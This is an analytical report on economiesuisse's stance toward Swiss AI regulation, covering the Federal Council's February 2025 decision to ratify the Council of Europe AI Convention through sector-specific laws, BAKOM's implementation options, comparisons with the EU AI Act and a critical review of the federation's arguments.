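# economiesuisse on Swiss AI Regulation and the Council of Europe AI Convention

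## What did Switzerland have to decide about AI regulation?

economiesuisse, the umbrella federation of Swiss business, wants Switzerland to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through the laws it already has, with changes only at selected points, as it argues in its dossier *KI in der Schweiz* (2026). On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, settled on a broadly similar course: it would ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and write the necessary rules, as far as possible, into the laws of individual sectors. economiesuisse welcomed the decision the same day in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), an article that does not mention the treaty.

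The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI (the Convention) is a treaty that sets out what states must do to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland, and is separate from the European Union (EU). The EU has its own law, the EU AI Act of 2024, which Switzerland does not have to adopt because it is not a member. The Swiss government therefore had to decide whether to join the Convention and how closely to follow the EU.

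### economiesuisse and the path of a Swiss bill

economiesuisse's members are mainly industry associations and cantonal chambers of commerce, along with some individual companies. It lobbies for them on economic policy, and Swiss procedure gives it a formal chance to do so before Parliament sees a bill. The Federal Council first sends a draft out for consultation (*Vernehmlassung*), in which cantons, parties and associations comment. It then revises the draft and submits it to Parliament with an explanatory dispatch. Both chambers must agree on the same text. Even then the law can fail, because 50,000 voters can force a referendum by signing a demand for one within 100 days of publication.

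Ratifying the Convention means going through the same stages, as the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) noted in *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the government's overview of options for regulating AI. The Federal Council requested this overview on 22 November 2023. In 2019 a working group of federal departments had found Swiss law broadly sufficient for AI, and since then the government had changed rules only in individual sectors. By late 2023 ChatGPT was in wide use, the Convention and the EU AI Act were being developed, and a member of the Swiss parliament had called for clarity about the law.

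Some 25 federal offices took part in the work, and businesses, researchers and civil society groups could present their positions during 2024. BAKOM also compared 20 countries and found no clear trend. The UK and Israel preferred sector-specific regulation, which puts AI rules in the laws for each field. Canada, Brazil and South Korea were then working on horizontal laws, which, like the EU's, cover AI across all sectors.

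### What the Convention requires

Delegates from 57 countries negotiated the Convention under a Swiss chair, and the Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024. It obliges states to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout the lifecycle of AI systems. Its principles are human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. Each state largely decides how to put these into practice. The Convention does not cover defence or most research and development, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security.

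The duties on risk assessment are more specific. The Federal Office of Justice explained them in *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), its briefing papers for a workshop on implementation. Under Article 16, a state must set up a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessments must be repeated, since some risks appear only after wide use or a technical change. They must include the views of the people affected, and the results must be documented. The measures should be more demanding when the harm is more severe or more likely. The Convention itself doesn't ban any use of AI, but a state that considers a use incompatible with human rights must examine whether a ban or a moratorium is necessary.

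Articles 14 and 15 cover remedies and procedural safeguards, so that people whose rights an AI system has affected can contest the outcome and complain to an authority. Article 26 calls for effective supervision of these obligations.

Much of the argument about the Convention concerns Article 3, which treats the state and private actors differently. A state must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must address the risks in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, but it may choose between applying the Convention's principles to them and taking other suitable measures. It must set out its choice in a formal declaration. A state may therefore regulate companies less strictly than its own authorities, but it cannot exempt them. BAKOM thought that self-regulation by industry, without any action by the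 state, would probably not meet the obligation.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a report by the digital policy advocacy group CAIDP. Civil society organisations alleged that the negotiators had weakened the text under American pressure, with Swiss help. Marti, a member of the Swiss parliament, put that allegation to the Federal Council in a formal question, which the legal website datenrecht.ch reproduces with the reply in *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*. The Federal Council answered on 14 May 2025 that it had achieved its negotiating aims. It said the wording on private actors took account of differences between legal systems, particularly outside Europe, so that more countries could ratify the treaty.

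The same reply states that the Convention's provisions are not directly applicable. *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Bär & Karrer, explains that the Convention does not directly bind private parties and that nobody can base a private claim on it. Swiss companies will have new duties only once Swiss legislation imposes them.

Even then, the Convention would require rules for only part of what companies do with AI. BAKOM concluded that the Convention covers the private sector only where fundamental rights have effect between private parties. These rights ordinarily protect people against the state, but they can also apply between private parties, either indirectly through a private-law rule or directly, where a person can enforce the right without one. An AI product that merely works badly would usually fall outside the Convention, although ordinary product and liability law would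 still apply.

Swiss law already meets some of the Convention's requirements. *Analyse juridique de base dans le cadre de l'état des lieux* (2024), the legal study behind the government overview by the Federal Office of Justice (Office fédéral de la justice), found that Swiss law applies fully to AI but needs additions before Switzerland can ratify. BAKOM's summary sorts the Convention's articles by how well existing law covers them. Protection of democratic processes looked sufficient, but the rules on transparency, remedies and procedural safeguards did not go far enough. Switzerland had only piecemeal provisions for the risk framework of Article 16 and the supervision of Article 26, and would need a new legal basis for them.

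The nearest existing instrument is the impact assessment in the Data Protection Act, which companies and federal bodies must carry out when their processing of personal data creates a high risk. The Bundesamt für Justiz judged it insufficient for the Convention. It does not apply to systems that neither train on personal data nor use any, and it does not directly cover rights such as protection from discrimination, especially in the private sector.

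### How the EU AI Act differs

The EU AI Act is mainly a law on product safety. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the duties grow with the risk:

- Systems with minimal risk carry no obligations.
- Systems with limited risk carry duties of transparency.
- High-risk systems must meet strict requirements before they reach the market, including risk assessment, good data quality and detailed documentation.
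- Systems with unacceptable risk, such as those that score people on their social behaviour, may not be sold or used in the EU, with some exceptions.

General-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks, have separate rules. The Act's basic distinction is between providers and users of AI systems, not between public and private actors. Providers of high-risk systems have most of the obligations. Swiss companies already have to comply if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the output of their systems. Switzerland still had to decide whether companies that serve only the Swiss market should face similar rules.

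### The options in the government overview

BAKOM described three approaches, each of which adds to the one before it.

Switzerland could continue regulating AI sector by sector, without ratifying the Convention. Each federal office would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need. A new rule might bind only a public body, such as the financial market supervisor FINMA, only companies, or both. This option would cost the least and leave business the most freedom. BAKOM objected that some problems recur in every sector. If each office wrote its own rules on explaining an AI-based decision, for example, companies would face differing requirements, and gaps and contradictions could remain.

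Alternatively, Switzerland could ratify the Convention while continuing its work in individual sectors. BAKOM outlined two versions of this approach. Minimal implementation (Option 1) would place heavier duties on the state than on private actors. More extensive implementation (Option 2) would give both duties of similar, though not necessarily identical, weight. The outlines are rough, and most entries below are examples of what the legislature might do.

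| Matter | Minimal implementation (Option 1) | More extensive implementation (Option 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems as well |
| Discrimination | Possible further measures, without any widening of constitutional guarantees | Possibly stronger protection against discrimination by private actors |
| Risk and impact assessments | Public bodies and a limited circle of private actors, in less detail | A wider circle of private actors, in more detail, possibly with confirmation by an authority |
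| Supervision | Existing authorities where possible, with power to investigate but not to issue rulings or penalties under the new rules | Possibly power to issue rulings and penalties |
| Coordination in the federal government | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

The Data Protection Act gives people a right to know when a decision about them is fully automated. Option 1 might also extend this right to partly automated decisions.

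According to BAKOM, ratification seemed to require some cross-sector measures under both versions, even if implementation was modest. BAKOM considered whether to put those measures into existing laws or a new one a question of drafting technique, to be decided later. Minimal implementation therefore does not rule out a new law on AI, though the government's decision could be read as a promise that there will be none.

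The most far-reaching approach was to ratify the Convention and also align Swiss law with the EU AI Act. Public and private providers and users of AI systems would then have duties that depended on the EU's risk classes. A company with no plans to export would have to meet the same standards as one selling to Germany. BAKOM thought a separate law would make sense for this approach, and it expected dense regulation and new barriers to imports from non-EU countries that had not followed the Act.

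In return, exporters might get easier access to the EU market, but copying the Act alone would not secure this. Switzerland and the EU have an agreement to accept each other's product testing. The Act affects 12 of the 20 product sectors in that agreement, and the two sides would have to extend the agreement to cover AI. BAKOM did not expect this before 2028, because the extension depended on a wider package of agreements with the EU.

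### The decision of 12 February 2025

The Federal Council chose to ratify the Convention and declined to model Swiss law on the EU AI Act. BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence*, the official summary of the decision, gives three aims: strengthen Switzerland as a location for innovation, safeguard fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and increase public trust in AI. Changes to the law should be as sector-specific as possible. Rules that apply across sectors should be limited to "central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection". The government's press release, *AI regulation* (2025), said that work on AI would continue in fields such as healthcare and transport.

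The limit on cross-sector rules still allows some, and data protection is only one example. The bill is also to deal with transparency, non-discrimination and supervision, none of which belongs to a single industry. In its reply to Marti, the Federal Council ruled out a horizontal law solely on the product safety of AI systems, but it did not exclude product rules for particular sectors or bans on particular practices. It thought it was too early to name any.

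The Federal Department of Justice and Police was to have a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a later date of spring 2027. The department responsible for communications was also to plan non-binding measures to accompany the law by the end of 2026, such as industry solutions and agreements under which companies declare their own compliance.

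It is less clear than some accounts suggest whether the Federal Council chose Option 1. The law firm CMS, in *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, described the decision as confirming the approach of ratification and adapting Swiss law accordingly, which fits either version. The official summary names neither. The government did say, as Fintech News Switzerland reported at the time, that the rules would apply primarily to state actors, which is the main feature of Option 1.

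Marti asked whether the government wanted only a minimal implementation or would seek a solution that also involved private actors. According to datenrecht.ch, the Federal Council again avoided calling the implementation minimal. It replied that the rules would mainly affect state actors, and that private actors would have responsibilities "where necessary", if their activities might affect fundamental rights. That is close to Option 1, under which some companies would also have duties. But the Federal Council did not commit itself on how many companies would have to assess their systems or whether supervisors could penalise them, which are the main differences between Options 1 and 2.

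Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, bringing the number of signatories to 15 (Council of Europe, 2025). Switzerland will be bound by the Convention's duties only if it ratifies, which requires Parliament's approval and, if enough voters demand it, a popular vote.

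## What has economiesuisse asked for?

economiesuisse published its first position paper on AI in July 2023, several months before the Federal Council requested its overview. It has repeated the central demand ever since: apply existing law, and change it only where it has gaps. It has said much less about the Convention, which it discussed in a short passage of a dossier in December 2023, five months before the Council of Europe adopted the final text.

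### The 2023 position paper and dossier

Erich Herzog, the federation's general counsel, announced the position paper on 3 July 2023. Herzog (2023), in *Positionspapier zum regulatorischen Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, wrote that the paper's main purpose was to find gaps, so that lawmakers could add rules on AI to existing laws as far as necessary. economiesuisse had worked on the paper for several months with experts from technology, science, law and business. The paper's subjects included ethics, transparency, data protection and liability. Herzog also wanted education and training to give Switzerland the expertise it would need. The announcement did not mention the EU or reject an AI law.

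That rejection came on 5 December 2023, two weeks after the Federal Council had requested its overview. In the dossier *KI in der Schweiz*, by Herzog and Leonie Ritscher, economiesuisse opposed any legislation specific to AI, "in particular regulation along the lines of the EU model". It would accept individual changes to existing laws if they were necessary, limited to specific points and as flexible as possible. It considered any concrete intervention premature for the moment. In *Kluge Rahmenbedingungen für die Künstliche Intelligenz*, a short article presenting the dossier, economiesuisse was a little more sceptical than Herzog had been in July. It said lawmakers should add to existing laws only if this was needed at all.

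The dossier also explains when the law needs to change. economiesuisse considered most Swiss law technology-neutral, meaning that it regulates conduct or effects whatever technology people use. A company that competes unfairly, for example, breaks the law on unfair competition whether or not it uses AI. economiesuisse therefore said courts should first apply the existing rules to AI and develop case law. Parliament should legislate only where interpretation does not give an adequate result, or where the law has a clear gap or leaves too much uncertainty.

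economiesuisse applied this test to several fields of law:

| Field | Existing law it relied on | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The constitutional ban, which mainly binds the state; personality rights; laws on gender equality and disability | No change for now |
| Data protection | The Data Protection Act, which the federal data protection commissioner had just confirmed applies directly to AI | No change for now |
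| Transparency | The same act's rules on automated decisions | People should know when AI has made a decision, but requirements should not be excessive |
| Contracts | Economic freedom and freedom of contract | Companies must remain free to personalise their offers |
| Intellectual property | Copyright and patent law | No urgent change; courts should settle open questions |
| Liability | The Product Liability Act, among others | Lawmakers should examine the open questions seriously |

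economiesuisse came closest to asking for new rules when it discussed liability. It gave the example of a robot lawnmower that cuts down a neighbour's flowers. The neighbour wants compensation from the owner, who will try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The outcome may depend on whether the mower was defective or merely made a bad decision. economiesuisse noted that it was unclear whether the Product Liability Act covered AI systems at all. The EU was revising its similar rules, partly because it is hard to say when a product that keeps developing is defective, and hard for injured people to prove their case. economiesuisse thought Swiss lawmakers should take up these questions too.

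economiesuisse also called Switzerland's approach to regulating distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains, exemplary. In 2019, instead of writing a blockchain law, lawmakers prepared a single bill that amended several existing laws to increase legal certainty, remove obstacles to the technology and limit new risks. A similar bill to carry out the Convention could therefore be consistent with economiesuisse's position, even though it opposes an AI law.

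### The Convention in the 2023 dossier

Delegates were still negotiating the Convention when economiesuisse published the dossier, which covered the negotiations in a survey of international developments. economiesuisse highlighted two points from them. The first was that people should be able to trace how an AI system reached a decision that may affect their lives, such as who gets a job. The second was that AI systems should respect human dignity, privacy and freedom, and so should not promote discrimination or surveillance.

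economiesuisse then drew three conclusions for Switzerland. As a member of the Council of Europe, the country would have to adopt the Convention's principles and duties. The changes needed would probably be limited, because Swiss law already largely covered basic principles such as non-discrimination in technology-neutral form. A final judgement had to wait for the definitive text.

The first conclusion was too strong. Members of the Council of Europe are free not to ratify its treaties, and the government overview later included the option of not ratifying. The passage neither supports nor opposes ratification, and the mistake makes this harder to interpret. If economiesuisse believed that Switzerland had no choice, it had little reason to say whether joining was a good idea.

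economiesuisse presented the second conclusion as a forecast. The only example it gave was non-discrimination. It did not discuss risk assessment or supervision, and the government's lawyers later found that Switzerland would need a new legal basis for both.

economiesuisse also mentioned the Council of Europe in the dossier's section on AI and the state. It described the federal administration's guidelines on AI, which call for a comprehensive impact assessment where a system is likely to affect fundamental rights, followed by continuous monitoring. It wrote that these developments ran parallel to those in the Council of Europe, and that part of the purpose was to stop public authorities from using AI in ways that are inappropriate in a free society. In this section, at least, it associated the Council of Europe's work with limits on the state rather than on companies.

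### The 2024 white paper

economiesuisse's next contribution was a joint one. It produced PwC's *KI-Standort Schweiz* (2024), a white paper published in November, with the consultancy and Swico, an association of the digital industry. The paper compares three courses for Switzerland: leave the law as it is, amend existing laws at selected points, or create a new AI law. It recommends selective amendment and concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits in the other two.

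The white paper took the same view of a new AI law as the dossier, but its view on leaving the law alone was new. In December 2023 economiesuisse had thought it too early for any concrete change. Eleven months later it put its name to a paper that treated inaction as a risk too. The white paper also described the path open to Switzerland as independent but internationally compatible, whereas the dossier had not asked for compatibility with foreign rules.

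### The statements of February 2025

economiesuisse published its response to the Federal Council's decision on the same day, 12 February 2025. The article was by Angela Anthamatten, deputy head of competition and regulation, and Lukas Federer, whose department covers digital policy. economiesuisse welcomed the decision and wrote that many Swiss laws were already "AI-ready". It made four main points:

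- Lawmakers should give targeted, sector-specific answers to concrete gaps and undesirable developments, and should not restrict the technology in advance to prevent problems.
- Non-binding measures, such as industry agreements and commitments by companies to declare their own compliance, should accompany legislation.
- Swiss rules should be compatible with foreign ones, especially the EU's, so that no new trade barriers arise.
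- Switzerland should not regulate along the lines of the EU AI Act, which offers "inspiring ideas" but is not a template to copy.

In the article, Anthamatten and Federer reported the Federal Council's plans for sector-specific rules, its limits on cross-sector rules and its non-binding measures, but not its commitment to ratify the Convention. The French version, economiesuisse's *Bonne nouvelle du Conseil fédéral* (2025), also omits this commitment.

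The article comes closest to addressing the Convention when it mentions cross-sector rules. economiesuisse reported, without objecting, that the Federal Council wanted such rules "only in a few areas relevant to fundamental rights". The word "few" was economiesuisse's own, since the official summary calls these areas "central". BAKOM had found that ratification seemed to require some cross-sector rules, so economiesuisse at least tacitly accepted a part of the plan that follows from the Convention. It did not say that it supported the Convention itself.

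Christoph Mäder, the federation's president, returned to the subject two weeks later in *Künstliche Intelligenz gescheit regeln*, an opinion piece for economiesuisse's newsletter dated 26 February 2025. He began by asking the chatbot Grok 3 what ideal Swiss regulation would look like, and thought its answer "not so stupid". Grok recommended flexible rules based on principles, which would focus on data protection, transparency and ethics and take international standards into account.

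Mäder's own demands were close to those of 12 February. He agreed with the Federal Council that Switzerland should build on existing law and adapt it only where there are "gaps or obstacles". Removing an obstacle can mean relaxing a rule. Lawmakers had also sought to remove obstacles with the bill on distributed ledgers. Mäder wanted Swiss law to be compatible with the rules in its main export markets, but without copying the EU's detailed legislation one to one. He wanted Switzerland to use whatever room this left for pragmatic solutions.

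Mäder mentioned the coming bill but did not say that it was meant to implement the Convention. The French text, economiesuisse's *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle de manière avisée* (2025), does not mention the treaty either.

### Did economiesuisse ask for minimal implementation?

economiesuisse does not appear to have asked explicitly for minimal implementation, the government overview's Option 1, in any public statement up to early December 2026.

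economiesuisse set out its most recent general position on AI in *Wenn der Nachwuchs ausbleibt*, a dossier of 5 March 2026 by its chief economist, Rudolf Minsch, and Nadine Wüthrich. The dossier is mainly about how AI could make up for a shrinking workforce, and regulation takes up one paragraph. There, economiesuisse asked for proportionate, principle-based rules that are open to new technology, reflect the level of risk and are internationally coordinated. It called existing law a solid basis, said lawmakers could close any gaps selectively, and wanted industry agreements or self-regulation as a supplement. The dossier does not mention the Convention or choose between the government's options.

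The claim that economiesuisse wants minimal implementation is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. In 2023 economiesuisse expected the Convention to require few changes, and it wanted any changes to Swiss law to be selective. It considered existing protection against discrimination by private parties adequate and stressed companies' freedom of contract. More extensive implementation might strengthen that protection and would require more companies to assess their systems, both of which would be hard to reconcile with the dossier. In February 2025 economiesuisse also welcomed a decision under which the new rules would mainly affect the state.

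These statements do not show that economiesuisse wanted Switzerland to ratify the Convention. Its preference for few, sector-specific rules is consistent with minimal implementation, but at least as consistent with staying out, which BAKOM thought would leave business the most freedom. The white paper does not settle this, because Switzerland could have amended its laws selectively without joining. At most, the evidence suggests that economiesuisse would probably prefer minimal implementation to the more extensive version if Switzerland ratifies.

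The statements also don't show that economiesuisse would accept everything in the minimal version. For example, that version might extend the right to know about automated decisions to partly automated ones. The right now covers only fully automated decisions, such as a mortgage rate that a computer sets without human involvement. In 2023 economiesuisse wrote that users "must know" when an AI system has made a decision, but in the same passage it called the Data Protection Act a suitable basis and warned against excessive requirements. It could cite that passage for or against a wider right.

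### What changed after 2023

In each of its own statements since July 2023, economiesuisse has wanted lawmakers to look for specific gaps and amend existing laws. It still opposes the EU's model and has not withdrawn its objection to an AI law.

The greatest change is in economiesuisse's position on the EU. In the 2023 dossier, economiesuisse called the EU's approach to digital policy very interventionist and argued that Switzerland would do better with its own rules. By February 2025, it had made compatibility with EU rules one of its demands and found useful ideas in the EU AI Act. Much of the change is probably because the Act had become law in the meantime, and exporters would have to comply with it whatever Switzerland decided. economiesuisse has not said which Swiss rules would have to match the EU's, or how closely.

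Non-binding measures also became more prominent in economiesuisse's requests. In 2023 it said companies should commit themselves to ethical guidelines, but industry agreements were not among its main demands. In 2025 it welcomed the government's plans for such agreements, and in 2026 it said flexible instruments of this kind were necessary alongside the law.

Its wording on an AI law also became narrower. The 2023 dossier rejected all AI-specific legislation and gave the EU's model as the main example. On 12 February 2025 economiesuisse rejected only regulation along the lines of the EU AI Act, and Mäder objected only to copying EU law in detail. This may be only a difference in emphasis, especially as the white paper had advised against a new AI law three months earlier. But the Federal Council has not ruled out putting the Convention's cross-sector rules into a short new law. The 2023 wording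 would commit economiesuisse to opposing such a law, but the February 2025 wording would not.

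## Do economiesuisse's arguments hold up?

economiesuisse makes four main arguments: existing law already covers most problems with AI, a special law would soon be out of date, Switzerland can stay compatible with the EU without copying its rules, and strict regulation would cost growth. The first is right about how widely Swiss law applies, but it overstates how much help that law gives people. The second and third are partly right. For the fourth, economiesuisse has a large growth forecast but little evidence about regulation.

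### Does existing law already cover AI?

In its 2023 dossier, economiesuisse reviewed the legal questions that AI raises and concluded that existing law almost always answers them adequately. Nine months later, the Office fédéral de la justice compared Swiss law with the Convention article by article and agreed on several points. Liability rules apply whether or not someone used AI. Existing procedural rights, such as the right to a hearing, apply fully. Data protection law covers AI's risks to privacy fairly completely.

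The disagreement is about whether people can use these rights in practice. A person treated unlawfully by an AI system may not know that a company used one, let alone how it reached its result. The Convention does not require new kinds of legal action, but it requires documentation of systems that could significantly affect human rights. People must also be able to get enough information to contest a decision. The Office fédéral de la justice found that Swiss law does not go that far. It also noted that developers, not the authorities, usually hold the relevant information.

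Discrimination by private companies shows the problem most clearly. The constitutional ban on discrimination binds the state, and only the guarantee of equal pay for women and men applies directly between private parties. Parliament has added protection in particular areas through laws such as the Gender Equality Act, which covers private employers. Elsewhere, people must rely on general rules such as the Civil Code's protection of personality. For example, a woman whom recruitment software rejects because of her sex can invoke the Gender Equality Act, while a man whom it rejects because of his age has only the general rules.

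Both would first have to find out the reason. The legal analysis describes a recruitment program Amazon developed, which learned from ten years of the company's hiring and systematically marked down women's CVs. Removing the entry for gender did not help, because the program could infer it from other details. Postcodes can similarly reveal something about a person's origin or income.

These gaps are older than AI. In 2016 the Federal Council declined to write an explicit ban on discrimination into private law or to make discrimination easier to prove in general. The Office fédéral de la justice thought that AI could make existing problems worse and spread them faster. It left the question of stronger protection to politicians, and thought that protection should not depend on whether a person or a machine discriminates. This supports economiesuisse's preference for technology-neutral law.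 But new rules on transparency and impact assessment appeared necessary to the Office in any case, because bias in AI systems is hard to detect and prove.

On transparency, it judged current law insufficient "at least for the public sector", but for companies it mainly raised the question of extending existing duties to inform people. It also found that Swiss law generally doesn't require anyone to label AI-generated content, and that lawmakers would need to widen the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

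economiesuisse replies that human decisions can be opaque and prejudiced too, and that well-trained AI may be fairer. That is true, but people need information about a system to tell whether it is one of the fairer ones. The gaps in documentation and information seem to meet economiesuisse's own test for when Parliament should legislate.

### A mortgage rate set by a computer

economiesuisse cites Article 21 of the Data Protection Act as a suitable rule that Swiss law already contains. Its example is a bank that lets a computer alone set a customer's mortgage rate.

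Article 21 requires the bank to tell the customer about a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data, if the decision has legal consequences or affects the customer significantly. The customer can then comment on the decision and ask for a person to review it. Under Article 25, the customer can also ask about the logic behind it. The bank must explain the basic assumptions but does not have to disclose its algorithm.

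The bank does not owe the customer this notice or review in two main cases: when the customer has expressly agreed to an automated decision, and when the decision directly concerns a contract and the bank grants the customer's request. So a customer who gets the rate they applied for has no claim under Article 21, but a customer the bank turns down usually does. It is less clear whether a customer has a claim if the bank offers the loan at a higher rate than they wanted.

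A more important limit is that Article 21 covers only fully automated decisions. If an employee approves the computer's figure, the article doesn't apply, even if the employee relied heavily on that figure. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the EU's similar rule more broadly, holding in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively. The Office fédéral de la justice thought that the ruling's effects in Switzerland were worth watching, but that any interpretation would have to take account of Swiss law.

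The Convention covers more than Article 21 because it also includes decisions based largely on an AI system's output. But it would matter for the bank only if the system could significantly affect fundamental rights that have effect between private parties. A high rate alone would probably not meet that condition, but a rate that is higher because the system treats a postcode as a sign of ethnic origin might.

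Applied to this example, the possible rules would probably work as follows:

| Rules | Computer sets the rate alone | Employee approves the computer's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act today | Right to know and to ask for human review, with exceptions | No such right under Article 21 |
| Minimal implementation (Option 1) | As today; a risk assessment only if the bank belongs to the limited circle of companies covered | Possibly a right to know that AI helped to set the rate |
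| More extensive implementation (Option 2) | As under Option 1, but the bank is more likely to need a detailed risk assessment and could face penalties | Possibly the same right to know, with the same wider duties for the bank |
| Swiss law modelled on the EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems, if the system assesses creditworthiness | The same duties |

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. A system that sets the interest rate by estimating how likely the customer is to default would probably be high-risk, while a calculator that applies the bank's standard rates to the size and length of the loan probably would not. For high-risk credit assessments, the Act requires lenders to examine the effects on fundamental rights. It also gives customers a right to an explanation, which can apply even if an employee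 made the final decision.

None of this would bind a Swiss bank that used the system only for customers in Switzerland. The Act could apply if the bank sent its offer to a customer living in France, because that customer would be using the system's output in the EU.

economiesuisse therefore chose the case that Swiss law handles best. In practice, as the Office fédéral de la justice pointed out, organisations often use AI only to support a decision, and Article 21 does not cover that.

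### Would an AI law soon be out of date?

economiesuisse argued in 2023 that nobody can define AI precisely in law, and that a Swiss AI law would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. It said that technical progress had already overtaken parts of the EU's planned rules.

The history of the EU AI Act gives this some support. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers had to add such rules later, but they did so before adopting the Act. Many of the Act's other rules depend on what people use AI for, so a rule on credit assessments still applies if banks switch to a new kind of model.

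Even without an AI law, Switzerland will have to decide which AI systems its rules cover. The Convention contains its own definition of an AI system, which resembles the EU's because both draw on the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Amendments to existing laws can also become outdated quickly. Article 21 took effect in September 2023, and within a year the government's lawyers had found that it did not cover many common uses of AI.

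economiesuisse's preferred model is the Swiss legislation on distributed ledgers, known as the DLT Act. It argues that the Act won broad support in Parliament because it built on existing law, and that it showed Switzerland could make room for innovation in this way. As a method of drafting, this could work for AI. The Office fédéral de la justice expected that carrying out the Convention would probably mean changing several laws, which a single bill could do.

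The comparison is weaker as a guide to what the bill should contain. The DLT Act dealt largely with finance and property. For example, it allowed companies to issue securities on a blockchain and clarified what happens to crypto assets if the firm holding them goes bankrupt. Businesses wanted many of these changes because they made new services possible. The Convention's main purpose is to protect people from harm, so its rules will impose duties on some organisations that use AI.

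AI's problems also recur across sectors, which is why BAKOM objected to a purely sector-by-sector approach. Its overview of sectoral regulation names transparency, data protection and discrimination as the main ones, although their importance varies. A bill on the DLT model could still deal with these by amending a general law such as the Data Protection Act, but its drafters would have to coordinate the changes carefully.

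In 2026 economiesuisse added that digital rules are hard to remove once they exist. Its evidence is the "digital omnibus", an EU package intended to simplify the bloc's rules on data, cybersecurity and AI. Angela Anthamatten and David Stauffacher of economiesuisse wrote in Netzwoche on 30 August (*Überbordende Digitalregulierung*, 2026) that politicians and civil society groups had resisted the package, and that the EU had withdrawn or weakened many of its simplifications. According to them, the package had mainly been reduced to a postponement of some AI duties to 2027 and 2028, and the other proposals were still in dispute. Under the original timetable, most of the AI Act would have applied from August 2026, and its rules for AI in certain regulated products from August 2027.

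This is economiesuisse's account of a process it wants Switzerland to learn from, so it is not neutral evidence. The postponement does suggest that the EU found its law harder to implement than expected. The stated aim of the European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), the proposal for the AI part of the package, was also to make the rules simpler to implement. But neither the postponement nor the proposal shows that the rules were out of date, and the EU has kept the Act.

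The difficulty of removing rules is a reason to write fewer of them, but it doesn't favour putting them in existing laws rather than in a new one, because Parliament might find it harder to undo amendments to ten laws than to repeal one.

### Can Switzerland be compatible without copying the EU?

The EU AI Act binds many Swiss companies whatever Switzerland decides, including some that don't sell AI systems in the EU. The Office fédéral de la justice gives the examples of a company that sends AI-generated texts to customers in the EU and a Swiss contractor that uses a high-risk system to process data for an EU client. Some of the Act's wording is unclear, but the Office expected the Act to apply broadly.

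Unlike economiesuisse, Gabriel Meier, a lawyer at MLL Legal, thinks Switzerland should adopt a cross-sector framework close to the EU AI Act. He told Swissinfo in *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* that one reason is that companies active in the EU have to comply anyway. But that also supports economiesuisse's case, because exporters can follow the EU's rules without a Swiss copy, which would mainly add duties for companies that serve only the Swiss market. Switzerland also has less need for such a law than the EU, which wanted, among other things, to prevent its member states from adopting conflicting rules.

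Meier's case is stronger for regulated products such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. The Swiss-EU agreement on product testing lets a manufacturer have a product tested once for both markets, but only if Swiss and EU laws are equivalent. Without equivalent rules on AI, the maker of a machine with a high-risk AI component must have an EU body check that the machine meets the AI Act's requirements, and must appoint a representative in the EU. The Office fédéral de la justice described these requirements as new technical barriers to trade.

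The representative might also break a Swiss law against performing official acts for a foreign state if it passed information held in Switzerland to EU authorities without permission.

For these products, economiesuisse's distinction between compatible and copied rules is hard to maintain. Swiss rules could use different words, but they would have to be equivalent to the EU's for mutual recognition to work. Switzerland has more freedom to differ in areas the agreement does not cover, such as bank lending or recruitment.

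But equivalent rules alone would not be enough to secure mutual recognition. Switzerland adopted medical device rules equivalent to the EU's, but in May 2021 the EU refused to update the agreement because the two sides had not settled wider questions about their relationship. Swiss manufacturers lost mutual recognition and had to use EU testing bodies. If Switzerland copied the AI Act before the EU agreed to extend the agreement, its manufacturers could end up with stricter rules at home and the same barriers abroad. economiesuisse therefore has good reason to oppose copying the Act now. But if the EU becomes willing to extend the agreement, some Swiss manufacturers would benefit from much closer alignment than economiesuisse generally supports.

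### Would strict rules cost growth?

Mäder, economiesuisse's president, wrote in his February 2025 opinion piece that AI could add CHF 80 to 85 billion a year to Switzerland's gross domestic product (GDP) if people use it intensively. He took the figure from a study that economiesuisse published with Google in 2024. In the same month as his piece, Swissinfo reported that economiesuisse was citing a forecast by Implement, a consultancy, that AI would increase the Swiss economy by 11%. This appears to be the same estimate, since CHF 80 to 85 billion is about 11% of an economy of CHF 750 billion.

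Mäder does not explain how the study reached the figure or when Switzerland would achieve the gain. Swissinfo says only "in the near future". The one assumption he mentions is intensive use, so the figure is an estimate of what AI could add under favourable conditions. Google also has an interest in a high number because it sells AI.

More importantly, the figure doesn't show how much regulation would reduce growth. Estimating that would require comparing growth under different rules, such as targeted amendments and a law on the EU's model, which Mäder doesn't do. If a stricter law reduced the gain by 1%, it would cost about CHF 0.8 billion a year, and if it reduced the gain by half, about CHF 40 billion. The study, as economiesuisse uses it, gives no reason to prefer either number.

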